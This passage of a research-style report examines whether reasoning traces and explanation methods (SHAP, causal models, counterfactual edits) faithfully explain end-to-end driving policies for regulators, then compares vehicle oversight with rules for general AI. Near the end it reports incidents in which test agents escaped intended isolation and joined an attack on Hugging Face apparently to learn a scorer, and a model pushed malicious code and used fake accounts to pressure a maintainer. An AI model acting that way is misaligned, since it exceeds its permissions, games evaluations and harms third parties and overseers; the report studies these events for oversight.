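Nvidia also used GPT-5 to check the automatic labels by breaking each trace into true-or-false questions. GPT-5's verdicts matched those of human checkers 92% of the time. The structured traces scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form ones.

These labels are better than vague ones, but they are still guesses, because recordings do not contain the driver's reason. The model learns to produce the sentence a labeller would have written about a person in the same situation. The labels do not describe what the network itself responds to, which may be something no labeller would think of.

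Human labellers also discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving. This is sensible for teaching a car to drive, but it leaves the model with few examples of accurate explanations for bad driving. If the car does something dangerous, the closest explanations in its training data are reasons for driving safely.

### Rewarding agreement between text and motion

Imitating the labels did not make text and motion agree reliably. In one of Nvidia's examples, the trace described the car stopping at a junction and then moving off, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. Nvidia therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the first, an AI model grades the trace from 0 to 5 against the reference trace. For the second, a simple program sorts the planned motion into basic actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gives 1 point if they match the decision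 in the text and 0 otherwise. The third rewards a smooth path that stays close to the human driver's and avoids collisions.

The results below come from a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Grade for the text | Agreement of text and motion | Distance from the human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
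| With the reward for good text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With the reward for agreement added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With the safety reward added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row should worry a regulator, because when Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the text, the text improved by almost half but became a worse guide to what the car would do. *Alpamayo-R1* warns that such training can produce fluent explanations with no causal connection to the driving. Adding the agreement reward solved much of that problem, but the program that computes the reward checks only the decision, not the reason for it. A car that brakes for a white van while its trace reads "yield to the pedestrian" gets the full reward, because the trace announced a slowdown and the car slowed down.

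*Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) describes another system with rule-based rewards for agreement. It notes that free-form reasons are easy to read but hard to turn into constraints a program can check, which is why developers restrict the format.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) extended the check to the steps before the decision. Their model generates a description of the scene, a justification for a move, the name of the move and a planned path, in that order. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to assess five links in this sequence, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the training labels, and its labels matched those of a majority of human judges in 87 to 95% of cases,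 depending on the link.

On about 20,000 German driving scenes, a model rewarded for these links gave fully consistent outputs 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The second model's paths were slightly more accurate, with an average error of 4.17 metres against 4.32. Because Gemini also graded the final test, part of the gain in consistency may reflect biases in Gemini's grading.

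The researchers then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model gave both a fitting reason and a fitting path in 7.6% of scenes, and the newer Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 4.6%. With so few scenes, this is about five successes against three, so the gap between the models is less informative than how low both scores are.

Foutter and colleagues also prove that consistency is not enough to establish that the trace carried the decision. If it did, every link would be consistent, but a model can also produce perfectly consistent text and compute the motion without using that text. Training for consistency therefore removes the contradictions that would have exposed an unfaithful trace, and may leave the trace unfaithful.

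### What fog and noise do to the text

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested whether a change in the trace can warn of a change in the path. The two Nvidia engineers ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded clips, with clean images and with eight artificial disturbances: darkness, glare, two levels of fog and four levels of noise. This gave 15,968 comparisons. They fixed the random seed so that chance could not cause a difference, and counted a trace as changed if even one word differed.

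The trace changed in 5,443 comparisons, about a third. The paths then differed by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the trace stayed the same. These figures are smaller than they sound. By the formula given in *Lost in Fog*, the measure combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} \lVert \hat{p}_t - \hat{p}'_t \rVert^2}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a typical gap at each point of about 2.7 metres with a changed trace and 0.5 metres with an unchanged one, which leaves the ratio between them at about five to one. The engineers count anything above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but on this reading a total of 5 metres is a typical gap of only 0.6 metres at each point.

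The table shows five of the eight disturbances. The model's average error on clean images was 2.00 metres.

| Disturbance | Traces that changed | Added error against the human path | Share of large deviations in which the trace also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.1% | 0.01 m | 78.7% |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 0.06 m | 76.5% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 0.09 m | 60.0% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 0.05 m | 63.5% |
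| Heaviest noise | 52.7% | 0.30 m | 63.3% |

A changed trace is thus a useful warning sign. When the trace changed, the path had deviated by more than the threshold 83% of the time. But the trace stayed the same in 35% of the large deviations, and this happened more often in heavy fog than in light fog. In a later comparison of explanation methods on the same clips, Priyadershi and colleagues found a changed trace in only 48.4% of the largest deviations. The model's wording was also just as confident with corrupted images as with clean ones when it asserted that the lane ahead was clear.

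The alarm also needs a clean image for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing traces from one moment to the next instead, but have not yet tested this.

Fog affects the images before the model generates the text or the path, so a common cause would explain the whole pattern. The engineers describe the link between text and path as a correlation, in which neither necessarily controls the other. They came closer to a causal test by cutting the text off after one token, which raised the average error from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. Generating the full text therefore helps the model drive, but the benefit could come from the extra computation or from running the model the way Nvidia trained it. The engineers acknowledge that a stronger test would substitute meaningless text of the same length.

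### Editing the trace

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran that test and several others on four models. They kept the images fixed, altered the model's own trace and let the model plan again. Any rewording may shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

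$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{original}}),$$

where $D$ is the average distance between two paths. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives their results in metres for three models on 349 recorded driving events. The last row is the full effect, with nothing subtracted.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
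|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the trace | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless tokens | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision using a template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank out the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path changes most when its written trace is removed and much less when the trace's meaning changes. For this model, the trace serves more as a required part of the format than as a reason for the path. A fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly on other recordings, and changing its written decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

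Alpamayo-1.5 comes closest to a model whose text influences its driving. All three changes to the text's meaning moved its path by about half a metre or more. Deleting the text barely moved the path, presumably because the model can plan from the images alone. Nvidia trained this version with reinforcement learning but released Alpamayo-R1 without that training, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened the text's influence. Even so, the largest effect of changing the text was only 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

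A model may drive safely even if changing its text has little effect on its driving. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone has changed the text to "the path is clear", the car should ignore the text. But the more a model relies on the images when the two conflict, the less its text can explain what it does. Developers who want both safe driving and text that explains it will have to accept some compromise, or find a test that shows whether a model ignores only false text or all text.

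Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that each trace had named, such as a stopped truck, and had the model generate new text and a new path. The new traces no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text depends on what the cameras show. Manalu and colleagues give examples of new paths that did not follow the new text, but they do not report how often this happened.

Their simplest test compared the direction stated in the unedited text with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA went the way it had stated in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, no better than a coin toss. The test may underrate the Alpamayo models because their vocabulary includes small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right still ends up to the right. Nvidia's own agreement score of 0.85 comes from a different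 model size and from matching individual steering and speed actions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but an inspector shown only one of them would get a very different impression of the technology from an inspector shown only the other.

### Other evidence on the same question

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) wrote reasoning for about 50,000 driving samples with the help of GPT-4.1, then trained models with different parts of the data missing. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, but leaving out the car's own motion and the route changed them a lot. A model with neither images nor reasoning planned at least as well as the full model. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training. The results fit the earlier finding that imitation-trained networks rely on the car's past motion. But the study compared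 separately trained models, so it can't show whether a particular model uses the text it generates.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene mattered to the car and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing. How well a model answered was almost unrelated to how well it planned (a correlation of -0.1), though 13 models is a small sample. The researchers also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's trace with contradictory ones in one scene, and its path stayed the same. Because they tested only one scene, this is weaker evidence than the half-metre shifts that Manalu and colleagues found over 349 events.

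The studies agree that a model can write good text or drive well without doing both, and that the link between the two differs between models and even between versions of one model. A large reasoning model also doesn't necessarily drive better than a smaller policy. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which have about ten billion, in Nvidia's own simulator.

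### Would a trace help after a crash?

Suppose the car in the collision at dusk had generated a trace ten times a second during the 1.8 seconds before it braked. An investigator might find "keep lane since the road ahead is clear" 18 times, followed by "stop for the pedestrian". This would suggest that the system did not register the pedestrian in time, and no recorder required today would provide this clue. Anyone could read the traces without special tools.

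The record would also be small. At roughly 200 bytes per trace, 14 seconds of traces take up 28 kilobytes, compared with 4.1 gigabytes for uncompressed images from eight cameras. Because the car generates the text as it drives, nobody can tailor it to the crash afterwards, provided the recorder protects it against tampering.

Developers also make other arguments for written reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that it allows safety checks during driving and gives engineers something to reward in training. According to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, a Chinese news report from August 2026, Nvidia has opened Alpamayo 2 Super to commercial use and says its outputs, including the reasoning, help developers verify driving decisions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say engineers can question and audit a model that states its reasons, which matters for certification under ISO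 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

The objections are more serious for an investigator than for an engineer improving a model. Priyadershi and colleagues note that a trace's vocabulary is fixed in training. If the network has learned to brake for white vans, but no labeller ever gave a van's colour as the reason for braking, the trace will probably contain a different reason. Traces are therefore least likely to include the causes an investigator most needs to discover.

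The cause a trace names is also unverified. "The road ahead is clear" might mean that the whole network missed the pedestrian, or that only the part generating text did, while the part planning the motion detected them but responded too weakly. The two faults would need different repairs.

If a developer rewards text for resembling a good driver's reasons, the model will learn to produce such text regardless of what the car is doing, even if no one intends to mislead. The incentive to make explanations sound acceptable would grow if regulators began to judge systems by their traces, because developers would then train models to produce what the regulator considers a good explanation.

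Developers' best reply is that they can test for these faults, and Nvidia's engineers have published several of the unfavourable results. The edits by Manalu and colleagues require only a copy of the model and its inputs. After the dusk collision, engineers could replay the 1.8 seconds with "stop for the pedestrian" inserted from the start. If the car then braked in time, the text had influenced the delay, and they could investigate why it was wrong. If the car still braked late, the trace would be a poor account of the cause. Either result would be more useful to an investigator than the sentence alone.

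### Whether a developer must keep the trace

None of the UN, EU or US federal recording rules discussed here expressly requires a developer to keep a reasoning trace. A developer could copy the trace into the reason field of UN Regulation 157 and the EU rules, but only for flagged events. California's rule doesn't cover the trace because it applies to sensor data, and the trace is an output of the model.

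Authorities and courts can still ask for traces that have been saved. A request like the one NHTSA sent Waymo about school buses could cover them, and so could a disclosure order under the EU's new liability directive. But if the car discards each trace when the next one appears, there is nothing to disclose. A developer that expects lawsuits has some reason not to save traces, since a trace such as "the road ahead is clear", recorded a second before a car hits someone, would be damaging in court.

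## Whether the techniques supply the evidence required

An explanation can be faithful and still be the wrong kind of evidence. If an assessor asks how a dark coat led to late braking, even an accurate list of the inputs that mattered most doesn't answer the question. The rules and standards contain six requirements that seem to call for an explanation of a learned policy. Developers can meet three of them without explaining the policy, and current techniques meet the other three only in part.

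### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues tried to match explanation techniques to the evidence that safety documents require. They searched AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 for passages that require explanatory evidence, and derived 19 criteria from them across seven stages of the system life cycle.

Under the four criteria for hazard identification, the evidence should contain a directed chain from cause to effect, quantify the effect, control for confounding (a common cause that makes two things look connected), and list the triggering conditions. Under the four for incident investigation, it should locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, establish whether the trigger was already known, and support an update of the safety case. The other 11 criteria cover requirements, data, model development, verification and monitoring on the road.

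The researchers scored six classes of method against every criterion. A class earned two points if its type of output could satisfy the criterion, one if it could do so partly and none otherwise. The scores did not take into account how well anyone had applied the methods.

| Method | Satisfied | Partly | Failed | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
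| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

The first two methods are causal and the other four are not. For each stage, the researchers compared the best method in each group. If the stage has a set $C$ of criteria, $\sigma(m)$ is the number of points that method $m$ earns on them, $K$ is the causal group and $N$ the other group, the gap is

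$$\Delta = \frac{\max_{m \in K}\sigma(m) - \max_{m \in N}\sigma(m)}{2|C|}.$$

At the hazard identification stage, a structural causal model earns all 8 points and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, earns 3, a gap of $(8 - 3)/8 = 62.5\%$. Incident investigation and data management each have a gap of 50%. The researchers call a stage "causal-necessary" if its gap is at least 30%, and only these three stages qualify. At the other four, non-causal methods do as well or better.

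Developers rarely use the methods that score best. Priyadershi and colleagues checked two surveys of the field, including the one by Kuznietsov and colleagues, and found no structural causal model or causal tracing at any stage in either.

### Why a ranked list can't replace a chain

A structural causal model is a directed graph of variables, with equations, that predicts what happens when one of them is changed. A small invented example shows what the arrows add. Let $D$ be darkness, from 0 in daylight to 1 at dusk. Let $C$ be the system's confidence that it sees a pedestrian, and $B$ the delay before it brakes, in seconds. In the first car, darkness lowers the confidence and low confidence delays the braking:

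$$C = 1 - 0.6D, \qquad B = 2.6 - 2C.$$

In the second car, darkness affects the confidence and the braking separately:

$$C = 1 - 0.6D, \qquad B = 0.6 + 1.2D.$$

Recordings of the two cars would be identical. By day both have a confidence of 1 and brake after 0.6 seconds, and at dusk both have a confidence of 0.4 and brake after 1.8 seconds. If engineers used SHAP on the recordings to rank what predicts late braking, they would get the same list for both cars.

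Suppose the developer improves pedestrian detection so that $C$ stays at 1 even at dusk. The first car's delay falls to 0.6 seconds. The second car's delay stays at 1.8 seconds because its braking never depended on $C$. The developer needs to know which car it has before choosing a repair, and only the arrows contain that information.

Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP at the level of association in Pearl's three-level hierarchy, which would mean it can't answer questions about interventions. That is correct for Shapley values computed from recordings, but not for all Shapley values. If engineers remove a pedestrian or a pair of brake lights from the scene and rerun the network, the resulting Shapley values are averages of real interventions. These values show how much each feature contributed, but they don't provide a causal graph showing the steps through which it acted.

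### The test on 1,996 driving clips

A method may have the right type of output and still give a wrong answer, so the researchers also tried three of the six methods on one Nvidia driving model. They made 39 disturbed versions of each of 1,996 recorded clips. The seven kinds of disturbance were brightness, darkness, noise, fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors, applied at several strengths. They measured how far each disturbance moved the planned path, and repeated the analysis with ten different divisions of the data.

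To obtain the structural causal model, the researchers used two standard algorithms to search the data for a graph. In all ten divisions, the graph linked brightness, darkness and noise to the path, but not fog, rain, motion blur or blocked sensors. A less strict statistical threshold recovered the link from fog. No threshold they tried recovered the other three, although all three did move the path. The researchers attribute this to weak effects and sparse data, which the statistical test could not handle.

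A much simpler calculation, which compared the path on the clean clip with the path on the disturbed one, found all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues added the fog themselves and changed nothing else in the clip, so the comparison is an intervention in Pearl's sense, although they group it with correlational evidence. The fitted graph was therefore less informative about these effects than the experiment that produced its data.

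The researchers applied SHAP to a second model that predicts how far the path will move, but that model explained only about 12% of the variation. For silent failures, in which the path changed but the reasoning trace did not, SHAP placed the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases. An engineer could use such a list to decide what to examine first, but would miss the cause almost half the time.

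The hardest task was closest to a real investigation. The researchers used their method to identify the root cause from downstream signals alone, without giving it data on which disturbance they had applied. It was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always choosing the most common answer.

One case shows how the three methods can fail together. The car was approaching a stop signal at low speed, and the researchers had brightened the images. The planned path moved by 32.37 metres. This figure presumably combines the gaps at all 64 points, as in the fog study, so the typical gap would be about 4 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and four of its top five features only described the shape of the path. The causal model had access to brightness because the researchers had recorded it in the data, but its own search for an anomaly identified a symptom further down the causal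 chain. The reasoning trace did not change, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had selected the case from those with unchanged traces.

Traces did better as a general warning. For monitoring on the road, the rubric gives them 4 points out of 6, the same as causal models. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that disturbances that changed more traces also moved the path more, with a correlation of 0.99 across eight conditions. The correlation was 0.53 for individual clips, so a developer could use changed traces more reliably to compare conditions such as fog and glare than to judge a single clip.

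### How much weight the rubric can bear

The ranking depends on criteria and scores that the researchers chose themselves, and nobody outside the team has repeated the scoring. They propose to recruit two or three external raters and promise to downgrade any verdict that the raters contest. Changing any single score by one step leaves every gap at 33% or more, so the ranking withstands a small error in one score, but a bias shared across the scores could still affect it.

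Their strict reading of "causal" matters more. They acknowledge that five of the 19 criteria formalise what a clause implies instead of following its wording. All five belong to the three of the seven stages where causal methods outperform the others. A reader who interpreted those clauses less strictly might find smaller gaps.

The first criterion also nearly settles the comparison in advance, because it requires a directed path from cause to hazard, and a structural causal model provides one by definition, even if every arrow is wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the right type of output as necessary but not sufficient. An authority that used their table to choose techniques would also have to test whether the arrows are right.

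All four authors work for Nvidia, which sells driving technology and supplied both the model and the clips. The result doesn't obviously favor Nvidia, since reasoning traces, the kind of explanation its own driving models produce, satisfy only three criteria. But the practical test covers only one model and one dataset.

### Causal models built by experiment

Engineers don't need to search for a causal graph if they control the variables. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* with a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. After a crash, each obstacle becomes a variable that is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it has been removed. The outcome is whether the car crashes in the same way. Because the experimenters decide which obstacles to remove, they know the direction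 of every arrow in the graph and can treat the network as a black box.

A crash can have two kinds of explanation, which people often confuse. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal prevents the crash. In one example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient, but so are 1, 5 and 6. The crash therefore still happens if only obstacle 1 or only obstacle 3 is removed, but removing both prevents it.

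Engineers who replay a crash with one change at a time can miss its causes when either of two conditions was enough to produce it. Suppose a car brakes late if a pedestrian wears a dark coat or stands against a dark hedge, and both were true on the night of the crash. Engineers who lightened only the coat, and then only the hedge, would see late braking each time and might dismiss both causes. They would have to lighten both at once.

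The number of combinations grows fast, so the method uses an approximate search that favours the elements with the most responsibility for the outcome. A second paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea from obstacles that are present or absent to quantities that vary, and weighs each cause by how large a change would have avoided the failure. For a pedestrian's coat, that would mean finding how much lighter in colour it had to be to avoid the failure.

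Both papers give an investigator causal claims backed by experiments, but those claims link the scene directly to the crash. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a longer causal chain, which runs through a functional insufficiency and an AI error. A method that treats the network as a black box can't identify those intermediate steps.

### What certification experts expect

People who certify products are less hopeful than the rubric's ranking might suggest. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts from German-speaking countries who knew about both explanation methods and certification. Three expected these methods to have a low effect on certification, three a low to medium effect, eight a medium effect and one a medium to high effect. None expected a high effect.

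Several of the experts interviewed described projects in which an explanation exposed an error or bias in a model. Most would accept explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proofs, but others thought the methods could never be robust or complete enough for complex systems. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. Many developers choose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, but the experts who knew its weaknesses were sceptical of its results.

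Two of the experts raised a problem that the rubric does not resolve. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation method can produce incorrect evidence even if nobody intends to mislead. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that the explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier must examine how the manufacturer produced it. Such an examination takes knowledge of machine learning that the EU regulation on driverless vehicles does not require its assessors to have.

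A third expert, with a background in neuroscience, questioned the demand, arguing that people also justify their decisions afterwards and that their stated reasons may differ from their real ones. A strict standard would therefore hold machines to something no driver can achieve. The comparison is fair but limited, because a developer can rerun its network, so it is reasonable to ask more of a developer than of a driver.

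The researchers recruited the participants through their own contacts and interviewed them in early 2024. Some of the experts were hopeful about methods that break a network's activity into concepts. Driving researchers have since tried these methods, and so far they have found only a weak match between what a feature responds to and how it affects braking.

*Explainable AI* (2026) takes a more optimistic view, proposing explainability as a route to formal certification and auditing. Its framework would check explanations against physical laws and other established knowledge of the field, and leave an audit trail for regulators. This suits a model of airflow or heat better than a driving policy, because physical laws determine whether a car can stop within 20 metres but not whether the network braked for the pedestrian or for the van behind.

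### A rival ranking that puts SHAP first

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reached nearly the opposite result. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires, and averaged the ratings. For the Act's rules on technical documentation, SHAP scores $(5 + 5 + 3)/15 = 0.87$ for faithfulness, $(4 + 4)/10 = 0.80$ for robustness and $3/5 = 0.60$ for level of detail. Its average of 0.76 is the highest of the ten methods, and it also came first for the other two sets of provisions.

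The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they address different questions. Sovrano and colleagues define an explanation as an answer that helps its audience understand, and they say legal explanations need not be purely causal. Their ten methods include no structural causal model, so they did not compare SHAP with one. Their ratings are also judgements about the literature, not measurements. They started with estimates from ChatGPT, all of which they revised, and they warn that the scores don't prove compliance.

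Even SHAP's top scores for faithfulness provide limited assurance about how a network will behave. In the earlier example, two networks had identical Shapley values, which were correct for both, but only one braked for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road.

The choice between the rankings could affect what evidence manufacturers must supply. The AI Act's articles on explanation mostly don't apply to vehicles, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle rules. If the Commission copied the documentation article as Sovrano and colleagues read it, a SHAP report might be enough to comply. If it instead followed Priyadershi and colleagues' reading of the ISO standards, the same report would fail at hazard identification.

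### Six demands compared with the techniques

The table lists the best available technique for each demand. "Met without explaining the policy" means that a developer can comply even if nobody knows why the network drives as it does.

| Demand | Best available technique | What it delivers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of each input (EU approval) | Changing one feature of the scene at a time and rerunning the policy | A measured effect for each feature | Partly met: the effects are causal, but they cover only the features and scenes that the developer chose. |
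| Realisation of the logic (EU approval) | Records of data selection, training and release tests | An account of how the network came about | Met without explaining the policy: the clause concerns how developers arrived at the logic, not what the logic is. |
| Logged reason (UN and EU recorders) | A code from a separate trigger or safety layer | An accurate label for the event | Met without explaining the policy: the rules set no standard for a reason that a label would fail. |
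| Crash narrative (NHTSA) | Sensor logs and video | A description of the crash | Met without explaining the policy: NHTSA asks for the events before, during and after the crash, not their technical cause. |
| Root cause (NHTSA investigations, ISO/PAS 8800) | Altered replay, with several changes combined where necessary | The conditions that led to the behaviour | Partly met: engineers can find the triggering condition but often not the weakness inside the network. |
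| Updated safety argument (UN Regulation 185, ISO/PAS 8800) | New tests and altered replays of the crash | Evidence that the known failure is gone | Partly met: the results offer little support for claims about encounters unlike those tested. |

Attention weights, which many networks already compute, are one possible measure of how much each input influences a driving policy. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) compared these weights with the effect of removing inputs. The planner they used, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so each input is an identifiable object. They removed each object in turn from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and called it relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

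On a straight single-lane road with one relevant object, attention identified that object 98.3% of the time. When two objects were relevant, it identified slightly less than half of them. At a stricter setting, half to four-fifths of the objects it identified made no real difference to the plan. In one junction scene, attention identified the car directly ahead, which was already leaving, and missed the car crossing the planner's path.

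The removal experiment is also limited by its high thresholds. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set them high because listing the same objects in a different order could change the plan by almost that much. As a result, an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant. A complete answer to the EU clause would have to mention that the order of the list affects the driving, which no engineer would have intended.

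Better techniques would change little about the second, third and fourth demands, which, as worded, don't require what the techniques provide. A developer's account of the logic could include named features like those Motzkus and Bernhard extracted, or the developer could copy a reasoning trace into the recorder, but an authority would have no clear basis for rejecting a file without them.

Manufacturers may soon have to explain root causes before approval as well as after a crash. In May 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed a clarification to the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. A manufacturer whose system was involved in a collision during its own road tests or an authority's confirmatory tests would have to analyse and explain the root cause. If the system had contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causal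 factors. For an end-to-end policy, much would depend on whether "dark clothing at dusk" counts as a root cause or only as the condition that revealed one.

Developers are building tools to find the causes of incidents, and these tools require different inputs. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes existing tools that rerun a scenario repeatedly with altered software or physical conditions. Its own approach, for heavy vehicles, uses only the recording of the incident and produces a ranked list of possible causes. That helps when nobody can reconstruct the scene, but the causes remain unconfirmed if engineers can't test them.

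*Bug2Scenario* (2026) uses a language model to read the data from a failure and propose causes, which the researchers treat as candidate explanations to be checked by running the software. Investigators could sensibly treat SHAP lists and reasoning traces the same way. If a trace reads "the road ahead is clear", for example, they would test that explanation by experiment before reporting it as a finding.

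The updated safety argument depends on whether the techniques supply the required evidence. The EU regulation (EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to have processes for managing safety gaps that appear after vehicles are registered, and for updating the vehicles if necessary. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes earlier approaches to the safety case as hard to apply to models that produce language, so developers of these models have less existing work to build on.

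Suppose the developer of the car in the dusk collision retrains its network, and the new version brakes in time in every replay with a dark coat. The developer can then defend a claim about dark coats, but unless it also knows why the old network reacted late, it has to guess which other pedestrians the new one might miss. The old network may, for example, have needed a strong contrast between a person and the background.

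## What the gaps suggest for oversight of general AI

Developers of general AI models, which people can use for many tasks, understand their trained networks no better than developers of driving policies do. Vehicle regulators still have four instruments for overseeing such networks: a mandatory recorder, incident reports with deadlines, an audited safety case and the power to demand data. In late 2026, the law on general AI has fairly close counterparts to the incident reports and the power to demand data, a partial counterpart to the safety case, and no counterpart to the recorder.

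### The AI Act, its code of practice and SB 53

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general models to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice from July 2025 turns these duties into detailed commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

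California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

| Instrument | For vehicles | Nearest duty for general AI | What is missing |
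|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Event data recorder and DSSAD | None for general models; EU logging rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 | A duty to record what an agent does |
| Incident reports | Five days for serious crashes (NHTSA) | Two to 15 days under the EU code; 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Near misses, and clear coverage of research models |
| Safety case | Assessed by an authority before approval (UN Regulation 185) | A report justifying the model's release (EU code); a published framework (SB 53) | Approval before release, and an agreed benchmark |
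| Demands for data | NHTSA's information requests | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model | Clear reach over research models, and a permanent independent investigator |

Two incidents from July 2026 show how much these gaps matter. In the first, OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit software weaknesses. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reconstructed the attack from logs in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

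In the second, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs.

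### What the agents' logs contained

METR's investigators had far better material than any required vehicle recorder provides. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and read the reasoning around it. A comparable record of the collision at dusk would contain everything the system had computed about the pedestrian.

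Such records take up little space. If a transcript averages five million tokens at four bytes each, 1,300 transcripts take up 26 gigabytes, about as much as 90 seconds of uncompressed images from eight cameras. Storage is therefore a weaker objection to a recording rule for text-based agents than to one for cars.

No recording rule applied, however, and the logs had defects that such a rule could have prevented. Individual actions had no timestamps, which EU rules require for every flag in a driverless vehicle's log. METR had to estimate the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. To estimate how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

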